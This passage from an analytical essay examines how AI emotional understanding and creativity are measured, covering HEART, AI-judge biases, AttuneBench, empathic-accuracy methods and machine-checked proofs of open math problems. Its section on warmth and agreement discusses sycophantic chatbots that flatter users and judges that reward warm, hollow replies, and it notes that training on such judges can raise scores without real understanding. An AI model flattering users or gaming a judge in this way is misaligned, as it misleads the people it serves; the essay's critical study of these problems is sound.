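The ratings and win rates in the table also don't fit the usual formula. GPT-5's rating implies that it would win about 66% of comparisons with the other entrants, but the AI judges chose it 86% of the time. The ratings may include human votes, which could be less one-sided, but HEART doesn't make this clear. Its margins of error also look too small. HEART sets the standard error of a model's Bradley-Terry strength at $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. Each comparison supplies at most $p(1-p)=0.25$ units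 of information, so in an ordinary fit the error is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$. If the study's 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly over the 18 entrants, that error would give each rating a margin of about ±10 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Polaris.

Polaris's results warrant extra caution because its maker led the study. Blind rating prevents open favoritism, but a company that trains a model for supportive conversation is likely to test for the same qualities it trained for.

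People did relatively better when the other person was hostile. They more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and advice that had worked in the regular dialogues. Leading models that had outperformed the average person on the regular dialogues only matched the average person on the hostile ones. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 hostile dialogues, but results on a larger benchmark, EIBench, were similar. EIBench has 2,222 scenarios in which a simulated user's emotions change after each turn. According to PulseAugur, current models did well at giving support but struggled to maintain boundaries.

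People also used a wider range of strategies than models did. HEART labeled each reply with any of 15 strategies, such as offering a new perspective or asking for clarification. Models relied more heavily on a few, especially reassurance and encouragement. As with PainterBench's drawings, raters who see one reply at a time can't notice this repetition.

The three-sentence limit probably influenced the ranking. GPT-5 came first here, where it had no room for the lists of solutions that counted against it in Lv and colleagues' study. Each result is valid for the instructions GPT-5 was given, but a user who sets no limit will probably get the lists.

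HEART ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, much lower than the 0.97 between the first EQ-Bench and MMLU. Among the index's six highest-scoring models, the correlation was only about 0.16. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but general ability evidently didn't determine the order at the top. GPT-4.1 mini (index score 42) ranked above Gemini 3 Pro Preview (65) on HEART. This is encouraging for the test's validity, although differences in style could produce the same pattern.

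### The case for AI judges

AI judges make very large tests practical. A person who spent a minute on each of HEART's 42,000 comparisons would need 700 hours. An AI judge can also apply the same instructions to a new model a year later, when a human panel will have changed. A leaderboard can therefore add models without starting again, as long as the judge model remains available.

AI judges can also agree with people fairly well. In a sample of 1,125 comparisons from HEART, they agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 79.5%. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used an AI judge to check for helpful and harmful behaviors in 48,540 simulated conversations, more than any affordable human panel could have read. In the cases that experts reviewed, the judge agreed with the majority of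 experts 83.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.67).

HEART's figures look less impressive once the AI judges' agreement with one another comes in. Pairs of AI judges agreed 85.9% of the time. Suppose all the judges, human and AI, were trying to detect the same quality and differed only in how often they made random mistakes. If people agree with each other at a rate $A_h$ and AI judges at a rate $A_m$, a person and an AI judge should agree at about

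$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\sqrt{(2A_h-1)(2A_m-1)}\right].$$

With 0.795 and 0.859, this is 83%, about four points more than the observed 78.7%. The gap may exist because the AI judges share preferences that people don't have, or because people and models find different pairs hard, which would also lower the observed figure.

Average agreement also depends on how easy the comparisons are. Almost any judge would prefer GPT-5's reply to one from a much weaker model. On pairs where the human raters had no clear consensus and the AI judges were also split, agreement between people and AI fell to 61.3%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Comparisons between two excellent listeners would probably look more like these pairs, so the 78.7% average is a poor guide to how well AI judges would recognize superhuman emotional understanding. Human votes wouldn't settle such cases either, for the reasons given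 earlier about judging work better than one's own.

In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The judges agreed well on whether a message called for flagging a crisis to a human, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, but alpha for empathy was only 0.24, the lowest of all the measures. AI judges seem much more dependable when the question is specific, which may also explain the good result in ImpactBench, where each judgment concerned one defined behavior.

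Keeman and Keeman also found that Gemini scored messages from Google's model 0.99 points higher, out of 5, than the other judges did. They call this self-preference, but much of it looks like leniency toward all the messages. Gemini's scores averaged 4.56 overall, and the other two judges' scores averaged 3.86. Since each company's model wrote a third of the messages, Gemini must have scored the other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher too. That leaves roughly 0.4 points for self-preference. Even this may be too high, because Gemini's scores for the other companies' messages averaged about 4.8 and had little room to rise.

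Pairwise comparison removes ordinary leniency, which AGC-Bench had to correct statistically, but it does not remove self-preference. HEART addressed this by never letting a judge assess models from its own family. EQ-Bench 3 had no such protection, since its only judge was a Claude model and Claude models were among the models it compared.

Researchers can also use human ratings to choose a judge. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a GPT-4o judge that scores the empathy of counseling replies from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote five versions of its instructions and kept the one whose scores agreed best with people's. This is sensible and takes little work, but the measured agreement for the chosen version will be slightly too high unless they measure it again on new ratings.

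### Warmth, length and agreement with the user

When HEART's AI judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favor warm replies that ignored the details of the dialogue, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." Keeman and Keeman observed a similar tendency. Their rubric allows at most 3 out of 5 for empathy when a message only performs validation, but judges still gave high scores to warm, hollow messages. They compared the judges with one psychologist, who had helped design the rubric and rated 173 of the messages used in the comparison. Their study is useful evidence of the bias's direction because HEART found the same one, but ratings from one person can't establish its size. Keeman and Keeman also released their own judge to address the problem.

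Researchers could measure how much a ranking depends on warmth with a simple control, a fake contestant that gives the same warm, well-written reply no matter what anyone says. It should finish last because it understands nothing. If it finished above people who had read the dialogue, the ranking would be measuring warmth. Neither EQ-Bench nor HEART reports such a control.

Length can mislead judges too. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, separates two reasons an AI judge might prefer an answer. One is desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. The other is the amount of information, which usually grows with length. More information may improve an answer about tax law, but a grieving person may need only one good sentence. EQ-Bench's truncation and HEART's three-sentence limit both reduce the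 problem, but truncation can cut off the point of a reply that builds up to it slowly.

Agreement with the user is harder to control. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. Suppose a woman writes, "My brother forgot my birthday, so I've told him not to come to my wedding." One model replies that she deserves people who value her. Another says the birthday must have hurt, then asks whether something else has been going on between them. The first reply may please her more, but the second shows more understanding, because a forgotten birthday is rarely enough to end a relationship.

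People tend to see sycophantic chatbots as empathic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people in three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. In the later studies, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. The ratings supported three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Sycophancy correlated with perceived empathy across the studies.

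Of the components of sycophancy, excitement was associated with favorable overall impressions of the chatbot, obsequiousness with unfavorable ones, and uncritical agreement with a mix of both. A model would therefore win the most votes by sounding enthusiastic and avoiding obvious flattery, which would make its sycophancy harder for judges to spot.

This evidence has limits. One of the empathy questions asked whether the chatbot showed genuine concern for the user's well-being, and a warm chatbot can score well on that without understanding anything. The raters were also reading other people's conversations. The users themselves may like it more than a bystander does when the chatbot agrees with them, or may notice sooner that it has missed the point.

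The results show that perceived empathy and sycophancy overlap, but they don't show that the leaders on EQ-Bench are sycophantic. The opposite could be true, since one of the eight criteria in version 3 rewards appropriate challenge. The EQ-Bench site also displays separate warmth and compliance scores for each model and leaves them out of the Elo rating, though the same qualities could still influence the judge when it compares two replies. Correlating the compliance scores with the Elo ratings would be a quick check, but a strong correlation would be hard to interpret because the site's definition of compliance includes following instructions as well as agreeing with the user.

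A better test would use pairs of matching scenarios. In one scenario, the user is right to be angry at her brother. In the other, a detail early in the conversation shows that he was in hospital on her birthday. A perceptive model should support her in the first and gently mention in the second that he was in hospital. A model that always agrees or always challenges would fail half the scenarios. Rehani and colleagues found that AI raters could distinguish the deliberately sycophantic chatbots from the others, so AI judges could probably score clear cases, but subtle ones would still need human judges.

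Training on the judges' preferences would make all these biases more serious. EIBench used the simulated user's changing emotions as a training signal for a small model, which improved on EIBench and on other tests. This progress may be real, but if the simulated user calms down whenever a reply is warm, the model will learn to be warm, and its score will rise whether or not it understands people any better.

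### The effect of an AI label

HEART's raters weren't told whether a person or an AI wrote each reply. Such labels affect how people judge empathy, as they do with short stories. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) gave people AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the reply. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed this.

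The label can't change how much understanding a reply contains, so researchers who want to measure understanding should hide it. They should hide it from AI judges too, which showed the same bias when judging literary writing. As with fiction, they should also ask raters afterwards which replies seemed AI-written, in case the style revealed the source.

Blind ratings are less suitable for predicting how much comfort a chatbot will give, because its users usually know it is a machine. Part of the value of sympathy is that someone chose to spend time on it. A friend who stays up late with someone and says something clumsy may comfort them more than a perfect paragraph from a chatbot, even if every blind judge prefers the paragraph.

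## Conversations scored against what the person felt

A person who took part in a conversation can report how it felt, while someone who reads it can only guess. Researchers can score a system by how closely its account matches the participant's report, a match psychologists call empathic accuracy. This avoids the problem of weak judges, because scorers only have to check whether the two descriptions agree, not decide whether a reply is perceptive.

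### Ickes's method and how well people do

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the standard procedure around 1990. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, used it with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and 326 White American students who tried to infer their thoughts. It has four steps:

1. A researcher films a person, called the target, in a conversation or interview.
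2. The target watches the recording, pauses it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
3. Observers watch the same recording, which stops at the same moments, and write down what they think was in the target's mind.
4. Several coders compare each guess with the target's report and give it a mark from 0 (different content) to 3 (the whole gist, with nothing wrong). The score is the average mark divided by 3, so marks of 1, 1 and 2 give 0.44.

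The method also works for people who know each other well. In *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003) filmed married couples trying to solve a problem in their marriage. Both spouses then recorded their own thoughts and feelings, so each could be both target and observer.

People get low scores. In an interview with Meet Innovators (2011), Ickes put the average at about 20% for strangers who have just met and 30% for close friends, against a baseline of about 5%. Married couples do about as well as close friends or slightly better, and scores above 60% are rare. Friends probably benefit from what they know about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study in which male friends outperformed strangers, and neither similar personalities nor more involved conversation explained the difference.

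Hodges and Kezer's students averaged only 9%, so the choice of targets and topics greatly affects scores. The men's thoughts seldom matched what they said aloud, but students did better when their guesses stayed close to the men's words. In earlier experiments that Hodges and Kezer review, observers who only heard a conversation did about as well as those who also saw it, and observers with only a transcript did better than those with only the video. A language model that reads text is therefore at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

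Ranking observers takes many guesses. In Hodges and Kezer's data, differences between observers accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Differences between targets and between moments accounted for another 19%, which leaves 70% unexplained. If all observers guess at the same $k$ moments, the reliability of an observer's average is roughly

$$\frac{0.11}{0.11+0.70/k}.$$

Each student saw between 12 and 24 moments. With 18 moments, the reliability is 0.74, and reaching 0.9 takes about 57 moments. Researchers who want to find the best human observers and compare a machine with them need much longer recordings than this study used.

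### Studies that include both people and language models

Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The human participants, 127 students, either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models judged both positive and negative emotions in the storytellers at least as accurately as the students did, even though the students who watched the videos could also see faces and hear voices. Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not make full use of the information in words.

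This is good evidence that models had reached the level of students at reading strangers' feelings, but it doesn't show how they compare with the storytellers' friends or with therapists. People are also probably easier to read when they are telling a story about their feelings than when they are hiding them during an argument.

Short texts are harder for everyone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it neutral. Six other people and five models then labeled every post. Li and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the guessed emotions that the author had marked) and recall $R$ (the share of the author's emotions that the guesser found):

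$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If an author marks joy and pride, and a reader guesses joy, relief and love, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

The models averaged 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the author averaged 0.32, and people who differed from the author on at least two of these averaged 0.28. The models beat the more similar group only on recall, 0.50 to 0.29, and precision was 0.38 for both.

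The scoring rule may explain part of this. Li and colleagues counted an emotion only if most members of a panel chose it. Models tend to agree with one another, so more of their labels win a majority, while correct guesses that only a few human readers make are discarded. Individual readers similar to the author had an average recall of 0.39, which suggests that voting did remove some of the human readers' correct labels. Comparing single readers with single models would be fairer.

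Many people also labeled their own posts as neutral although the wording was clearly emotional. They may have felt little while writing, or they may have labeled carelessly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no outsider can verify which.

A model may also learn what observers usually conclude rather than what the person feels. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) found that GPT-4 was especially good at matching the emotions people attribute to others in stereotypical scenarios. Such a model would do well on consensus answer keys but misread anyone who reacts unusually, a mistake that scoring against self-reports exposes.

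### How AttuneBench works

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, May 2026) applies the idea to conversations with chatbots. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with older chatbots such as GPT-4o mini, on topics including debt, siblings and breakups. Unlike the synthetic personas in EQ-Bench, these participants could report what they felt.

Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation on 20 words from a standard psychological questionnaire. They could also tag any turn with one of the words. Afterwards they answered yes-or-no questions about what each of the chatbot's replies did and what they would have wanted it to do, such as ask a follow-up question. The chatbot then used these answers to write a second reply. The participant also wrote an ideal reply and compared all three.

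Eleven newer models later read the conversations turn by turn, without seeing what came next, and predicted the participants' answers. The table shows eight of these models. Kendall's tau compares a model's ranking of the three replies with the participant's. "Wanted behavior" is the share of yes-or-no preferences the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Composite (0–100) | Preference accuracy | Kendall's tau | Wanted behavior | F1 for emotion labels |
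|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.637 | 0.30 | 77% | 0.138 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.538 | 0.02 | 82% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.646 | 0.34 | 77% | 0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 0.503 | −0.02 | 82% | 0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.450 | −0.13 | 82% | 0.106 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.517 | 0.03 | 83% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 0.470 | −0.14 | 80% | 0.138 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.461 | −0.13 | 78% | 0.135 |

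The composite scores of all 11 models fall between 50.1 and 54.3. The range is narrow partly because the composite averages tasks on which different models do well. Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred but the worst at predicting which behaviors the participant wanted. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* sensibly advises users to read the separate scores.

Preference accuracy separates the models better. Guessing gives about 0.5, and the best score was 0.646, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Five models had a negative tau, so on average they ranked the replies opposite to the participants. Two of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were so close to zero that their rankings were practically random. The other three were more clearly wrong, perhaps because they favored polished chatbot prose over the replies participants had written for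 themselves.

The participants' own replies also make the good scores harder to interpret. People probably tend to like a reply they have just written to suit themselves, so a model could do well by spotting which reply a person wrote, without understanding what that person needed. Scoring only the choice between the two chatbot replies would remove this shortcut.

The models scored almost the same on emotion labels. Ten of the 11 had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and the choice of model explained only 0.3% of the variation in these scores, compared with 20% of the variation in preference accuracy. The models may be equally good at reading emotions, but the vocabulary at least partly explains the similar scores. The 20 mood words include both "scared" and "afraid", but not "sad", "angry" or "relieved". A grieving participant might choose "distressed", and a model that answered "upset" would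 get no credit. A second version of the score gives partial credit for words with similar meanings, but the models still ranged only from 0.227 to 0.278. Tagging was also optional, so a missing label doesn't mean the participant felt nothing.

### What 11 participants can show

Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, while another supplied only two. If participants differ a lot from one another, an average over all the conversations is about as informative as an average over roughly six people who each contributed equally. The six comes from $200^2/\sum n_i^2$, where $n_i$ is the number of conversations from participant $i$.

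Treating each participant as a single observation is safer. Opus 4.7's preference accuracy ranged from 0.542 to 0.775 across the 11 participants, above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its average, with participants weighted equally, is 0.627 with a 95% margin of about ±0.05, so its advantage over guessing would very probably hold for similar people. One of the two Opus models came first for seven of the 11 participants, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if all the models were equally good.

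Conclusions about kinds of people are much less reliable. Under the partial-credit score, models averaged 0.310 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. The gap appeared in all 11 models, but all were tested on the same six people without a diagnosis and the same five with one, so their agreement adds little evidence. One or two unusually hard-to-read participants could account for much of the gap.

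*Introducing AttuneBench*, an article by Pareto, the data company that built the benchmark with Thoughtful Lab, calls the gap worrying, and research on people offers some support for that concern. In *Do you feel me?*, human observers read happiness less accurately in autistic narrators than in others (0.78 against 0.87), and sadness too (0.86 against 0.91). If both people and models misread the same group, a model that reads it well could outperform most human listeners with that group.

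### The human observers

Three people did the same prediction task on seven of the conversations. Their preference accuracy was 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, while the 11 models averaged 0.542 on those conversations. Picking the best model for each conversation after seeing the results gives 0.665. This overstates the models' accuracy, and one of the three people still scored higher.

The people scored between 74% and 81% on wanted behavior, and the models averaged 80%. The people did better on emotion labels, with an F1 of 0.168 to 0.192 compared with the models' best of 0.141, but the models' figure comes from all 200 conversations, so the two are not directly comparable.

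One result seems to come from an error in the set-up. When the human observers had to say what a participant wanted from the conversation, such as to vent or to think through a decision, they scored between 0.07 and 0.19. GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 across the full set. Participants could choose up to two goals from a list of six. Picking one at random would score about 0.17, so the observers did no better than chance, though most people could surely do better on this question. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the observers may have selected too few goals.

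Seven conversations are far too few for a human baseline, and the observers were neither friends of the participants nor therapists. Leading companies have since released stronger models. AttuneBench therefore can't yet show whether any system is near-human at this task, although the data needed from human observers are easy to collect.

### How noisy reports limit the score

A perfect reader of emotions would still not get full marks, because people's reports of their own feelings contain random error. Suppose a report $X$ equals the actual feeling $T$ plus an error that has nothing to do with it. The reliability $\rho$ of the report is the share of its variance that comes from the feeling, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. A perfect reader knows $T$, and the correlation between $T$ and $X$ is

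$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(T,X)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X}=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=\sqrt{\rho}.$$

With a reliability of 0.7, the perfect reader reaches only about 0.84.

Despite the cap, the test can still show that a system is better than people. If an observer's guesses have a correlation of $c$ with the actual feeling, their correlation with the report will be $c\sqrt{\rho}$. A close friend with a true correlation of 0.60 would score 0.50, and a system with 0.90 would score 0.75. The noise shrinks the gap without changing the order. A system can therefore beat friends, partners and therapists on this test even if none of them could have recognized that its answers were better, because the answers are scored against the target's report.

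Telling two excellent systems apart is harder. A system with a true correlation of 0.95 would score 0.79, only slightly below the perfect reader's 0.84. Detecting that difference takes about 1,000 independent reports for each system.

Averaging several reports of the same feeling raises the highest possible correlation. Two reports, each with a reliability of 0.7, have a combined reliability of 0.82, which allows a correlation of up to 0.91. But feelings pass, so a second report a week later also measures the person's memory. Asking several questions about the same moment in one sitting is more practical.

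AttuneBench contains a small, accidental test of this noise. One of the three human observers had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later had to predict their own answers. They matched only 60% of their earlier preferences. If each answer independently reflects a stable preference with probability $q$, two sets of answers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. An agreement of 60% implies that $q$ is about 0.72, so even a perfect reader could predict only about 72% of the choices. Opus 4.7's 0.646 is much more impressive against that cap than against a maximum of 1. A single conversation can't establish the cap, but every participant could repeat part of the task to estimate it.

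The same check would help explain Ickes's upper limit of about 60%. Ickes attributes the limit partly to the complexity of the inferences. If that is the cause, a better reader could exceed it, but the limit could also reflect vague reports and disagreement among coders. Researchers could invite targets back after a month to guess their own recorded thoughts. A score of 90% would mean there was plenty of room to outscore the best human observers, while a score of 60% would mean a superhuman system had little room to do so.

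### When the system says "angry" and the person says no

The formula accounts only for random error. Someone who always says "I'm fine" gives perfectly reliable reports, so a system will get full marks for predicting "fine" every time and lose marks for correctly recognizing when the person isn't.

Suppose Marcus tells a chatbot that a colleague presented his work as her own. The system infers that he is angry. Marcus reports that he was tired and not angry at all. The next day he refuses to cover the colleague's shift, though he has always covered for her before.

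On one view, Marcus is the authority on what he felt, because nobody else has access to his experience. Pareto takes this view, saying that "only the participant in a conversation knows what they felt". The rule also protects the test, because if the system could dismiss a denial as a lack of self-knowledge, no answer Marcus gave could count against it. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that insists people are angry when they say they aren't would be infuriating and could undermine their trust in their own judgment.

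The opposing view is that people can be wrong about their own emotions or unwilling to admit them. Most people have said "I'm not angry" in a raised voice and realized an hour later that they were. On this view, anger is partly a tendency to act in certain ways, such as holding a grudge or refusing favors, so what Marcus does next is evidence about what he felt. Lubrano and colleagues accept that some participants may have held back on sensitive topics, another reason not to treat every report as final.

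Physiological evidence is of limited use. A racing heart suggests that Marcus was agitated, so it could count against a report of complete calm. But it fits fear or excitement as well as anger, so it couldn't show that "angry" was a better description than "anxious".

Later behavior is more informative, though one action rarely settles the matter. Suppose experience suggests that the system is right in 30% of such disputes. Suppose also that angry people refuse a favor 60% of the time and others 20%. After the refusal, the odds that Marcus was angry are

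$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.6}{0.2}\approx1.29,$$

which is a probability of 56%. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 79%. Marcus might have refused because he was tired, as he said.

Marcus has the best evidence of what he was aware of feeling, but outsiders may have better evidence of what he is likely to do, so researchers can keep two scores. In the first, the system is marked wrong if Marcus denies feeling what it says he felt. In the second, the system makes a specific prediction that Marcus's own account would not support, such as that he will stop doing favors for the colleague. The researchers check the prediction later and should keep it secret from Marcus until then, because telling someone that he is angry can make him angry, or persuade him that he was.

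### The computer-versus-spouse study as a model

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published a personality study that used much of this design. Facebook users filled in a personality questionnaire, and a program learned to predict their results from the pages they had liked. Friends and relatives filled in a short questionnaire about the same users. The average correlation with the users' self-ratings was 0.56 for the program's predictions and 0.49 for the friends' and relatives' ratings.

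The study also measured how many Likes the program needed to beat people who knew the user. According to the University of Cambridge, it needed 10 to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227. These thresholds are more informative than a single score because they compare the program with people of varying closeness to the user. A study of emotions could likewise report how many minutes of conversation a system needs to match a stranger, a close friend and a partner.

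The program had an advantage over the friends and relatives because it had learned from thousands of other users how Likes relate to answers on that questionnaire. Such training doesn't free a program from human error. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* makes this objection to another study, which trained a network to infer personality from photographs and presented this as a way around the limits of human raters, although its labels also came from people rating themselves.

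Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell partly answered this concern by comparing the judgments with outcomes such as substance use, physical health and political attitudes. The program generally predicted these better than friends and relatives did, and predicted some better than the users' own personality ratings did. Evidence of this kind would support the system against Marcus, although users in the study had reported many of the outcomes themselves.

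A version for emotions could combine this design with Ickes's method. Each participant would hold a recorded conversation and report what they felt at several dozen moments in it. A close friend, a partner, an experienced therapist and the system would each guess what the participant felt at those moments. They would also make sealed predictions about what the participant would do over the next two weeks. Each participant's closest friend is a much stronger human baseline than a panel of strangers. If the system beat the closest friends of all 299 randomly chosen participants, researchers could be 95% confident, by the method used earlier for human samples, that it was better than at least 99% of such friends.

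To make the comparison fair, the researchers would need to run it twice. In the first round, everyone would see only the recording, although the friend would still have years of shared history with the participant. In the second, the system would also get old messages between the participant and the friend, with the consent of both. If the system beat the friend only in the second round, that would show it can use a shared history better than a friend can, while beating the friend in the first round would be more surprising.

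The predictions would still need careful interpretation because feelings can pass quickly. Personality changes slowly, so a questionnaire from last month remains useful, but a feeling may be gone before it affects anything the participant does. A system could also predict behavior from habit, such as always canceling plans on Fridays, without understanding the feeling behind it. The researchers should therefore check whether adding the system's account of the feeling makes the predictions more accurate than using only the participant's past behavior and own report.

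## Tests decided by outcomes: open problems and persuasion contests

Some abilities produce a result that anyone can check or count, such as a proof or a sum of money raised. Testers can then check whether the system got a result that the best people did not, without having anyone judge the quality of its work. Since nobody has to appreciate the work to score it, the judges' ability doesn't limit how high the test can measure. The hard part is working out which ability produced the result.

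Mathematics suits this design better than any other creative field. Mathematicians have published long lists of unsolved problems, and a solution to one of them fits the standard definition of creativity. It is original because nobody had it before, and effective because it is correct.

### Two problems that AI settled in late 2026

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. Ripples can pile up into a tall peak, but the peak soon disperses, so a wave averaged over time should be smoother than it is at its worst moment. The conjecture specifies how much smoother. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October 2026. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and people had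 settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

The second problem is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, $n-d$. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a diameter of $1.05(n-d)$. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is still open, says that some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ always bounds the diameter. It matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization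 problems, because the textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to settle the conjecture. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers expected it to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, which gives a family of polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

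### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Huiberts had not looked at the Hirsch proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. This makes Lean useful for testing superhuman ability, since someone who could neither find nor follow a proof can still mark it correctly. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), but this is much less work than checking the argument.

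Many AI results don't have such a certificate yet. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields from OpenAI's repository as of 7 October. The repository carries a warning that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems.

A checked proof of an open problem shows that the system did something no person is known to have done. The comparison group is everyone who has worked on the problem. That is far better than a random sample, since no practical sample can establish a human maximum. But the proof doesn't show that no person could have found it, or that the system is better than people at mathematics in general.

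The second inference fails because open problems are a biased sample. Suppose people and a system can each solve half of the problems in a field, and that their successes are independent. People solve their half. The system then solves half of the remaining problems, none of which people had solved. Anyone who looked only at the open problems would call the system superhuman, although it and people are equally able.

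The remedy is to test the system on problems that people have also solved but whose answers it can't have seen. A project called First Proof used ten research problems that its authors had solved without publishing the solutions. A couple of the problems had been open for years before the authors solved them. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its model's attempts, submitted in February, were probably correct. That model is long out of date. If a current system solved all ten of a fresh set, and also kept solving open problems, we could no longer explain its record by saying that its strengths are different from people's but equal overall.

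### Reuse, difficulty and search

An open problem can be used only once, because the published proof can end up in the next model's training data and a weaker system may then reproduce it. Researchers also can't measure reliability from one success. They need many open problems of similar difficulty, but item response theory can't place unsolved problems on a common scale, so they can't calculate whether the local smoothing conjecture was harder than the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

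Computing power complicates the question of credit. Because Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of wrong ones, a system can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

A system that solves an open problem once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, has a 95% chance of solving it within 3,000. The published proof would look the same as one that came from a single insight.

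Counterexamples seem especially open to this. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample needs only one object and "permission to keep guessing until you have it". An AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, and Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, thinks it did so by combining learned intuition with extensive computational search.

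The Hirsch disproof doesn't fit this description well, although it is formally a counterexample. Huiberts reports, relying on a chatbot, that the smallest polytope in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. No computer could list its corners and measure the distances between them. The model had to design a family of shapes and prove that their diameters grow as required. It may still have searched through many proof strategies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the instructions, or how much people steered the work.

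An earlier result can be credited more clearly to the model itself. In May 2026, a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model without an added system for searching through proof strategies.

The human record also comes from a kind of search. Hundreds of mathematicians may try a famous problem over several decades, and only the attempt that works becomes known. A machine's proof therefore still counts if it took heavy computing, but it is weak evidence of how good a single attempt by the system is, which is the measure needed to compare the system with one mathematician.

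### Whether solving a problem is creative

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, because mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work properly.

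The medallists' argument about validity is that a measure that tracks insight in people may stop tracking it in machines. This happened with the Divergent Association Task, on which a program that searches a list of nouns outscores nearly everyone. The argument shows that one can no longer assume AI proofs contain insight, though they still may.

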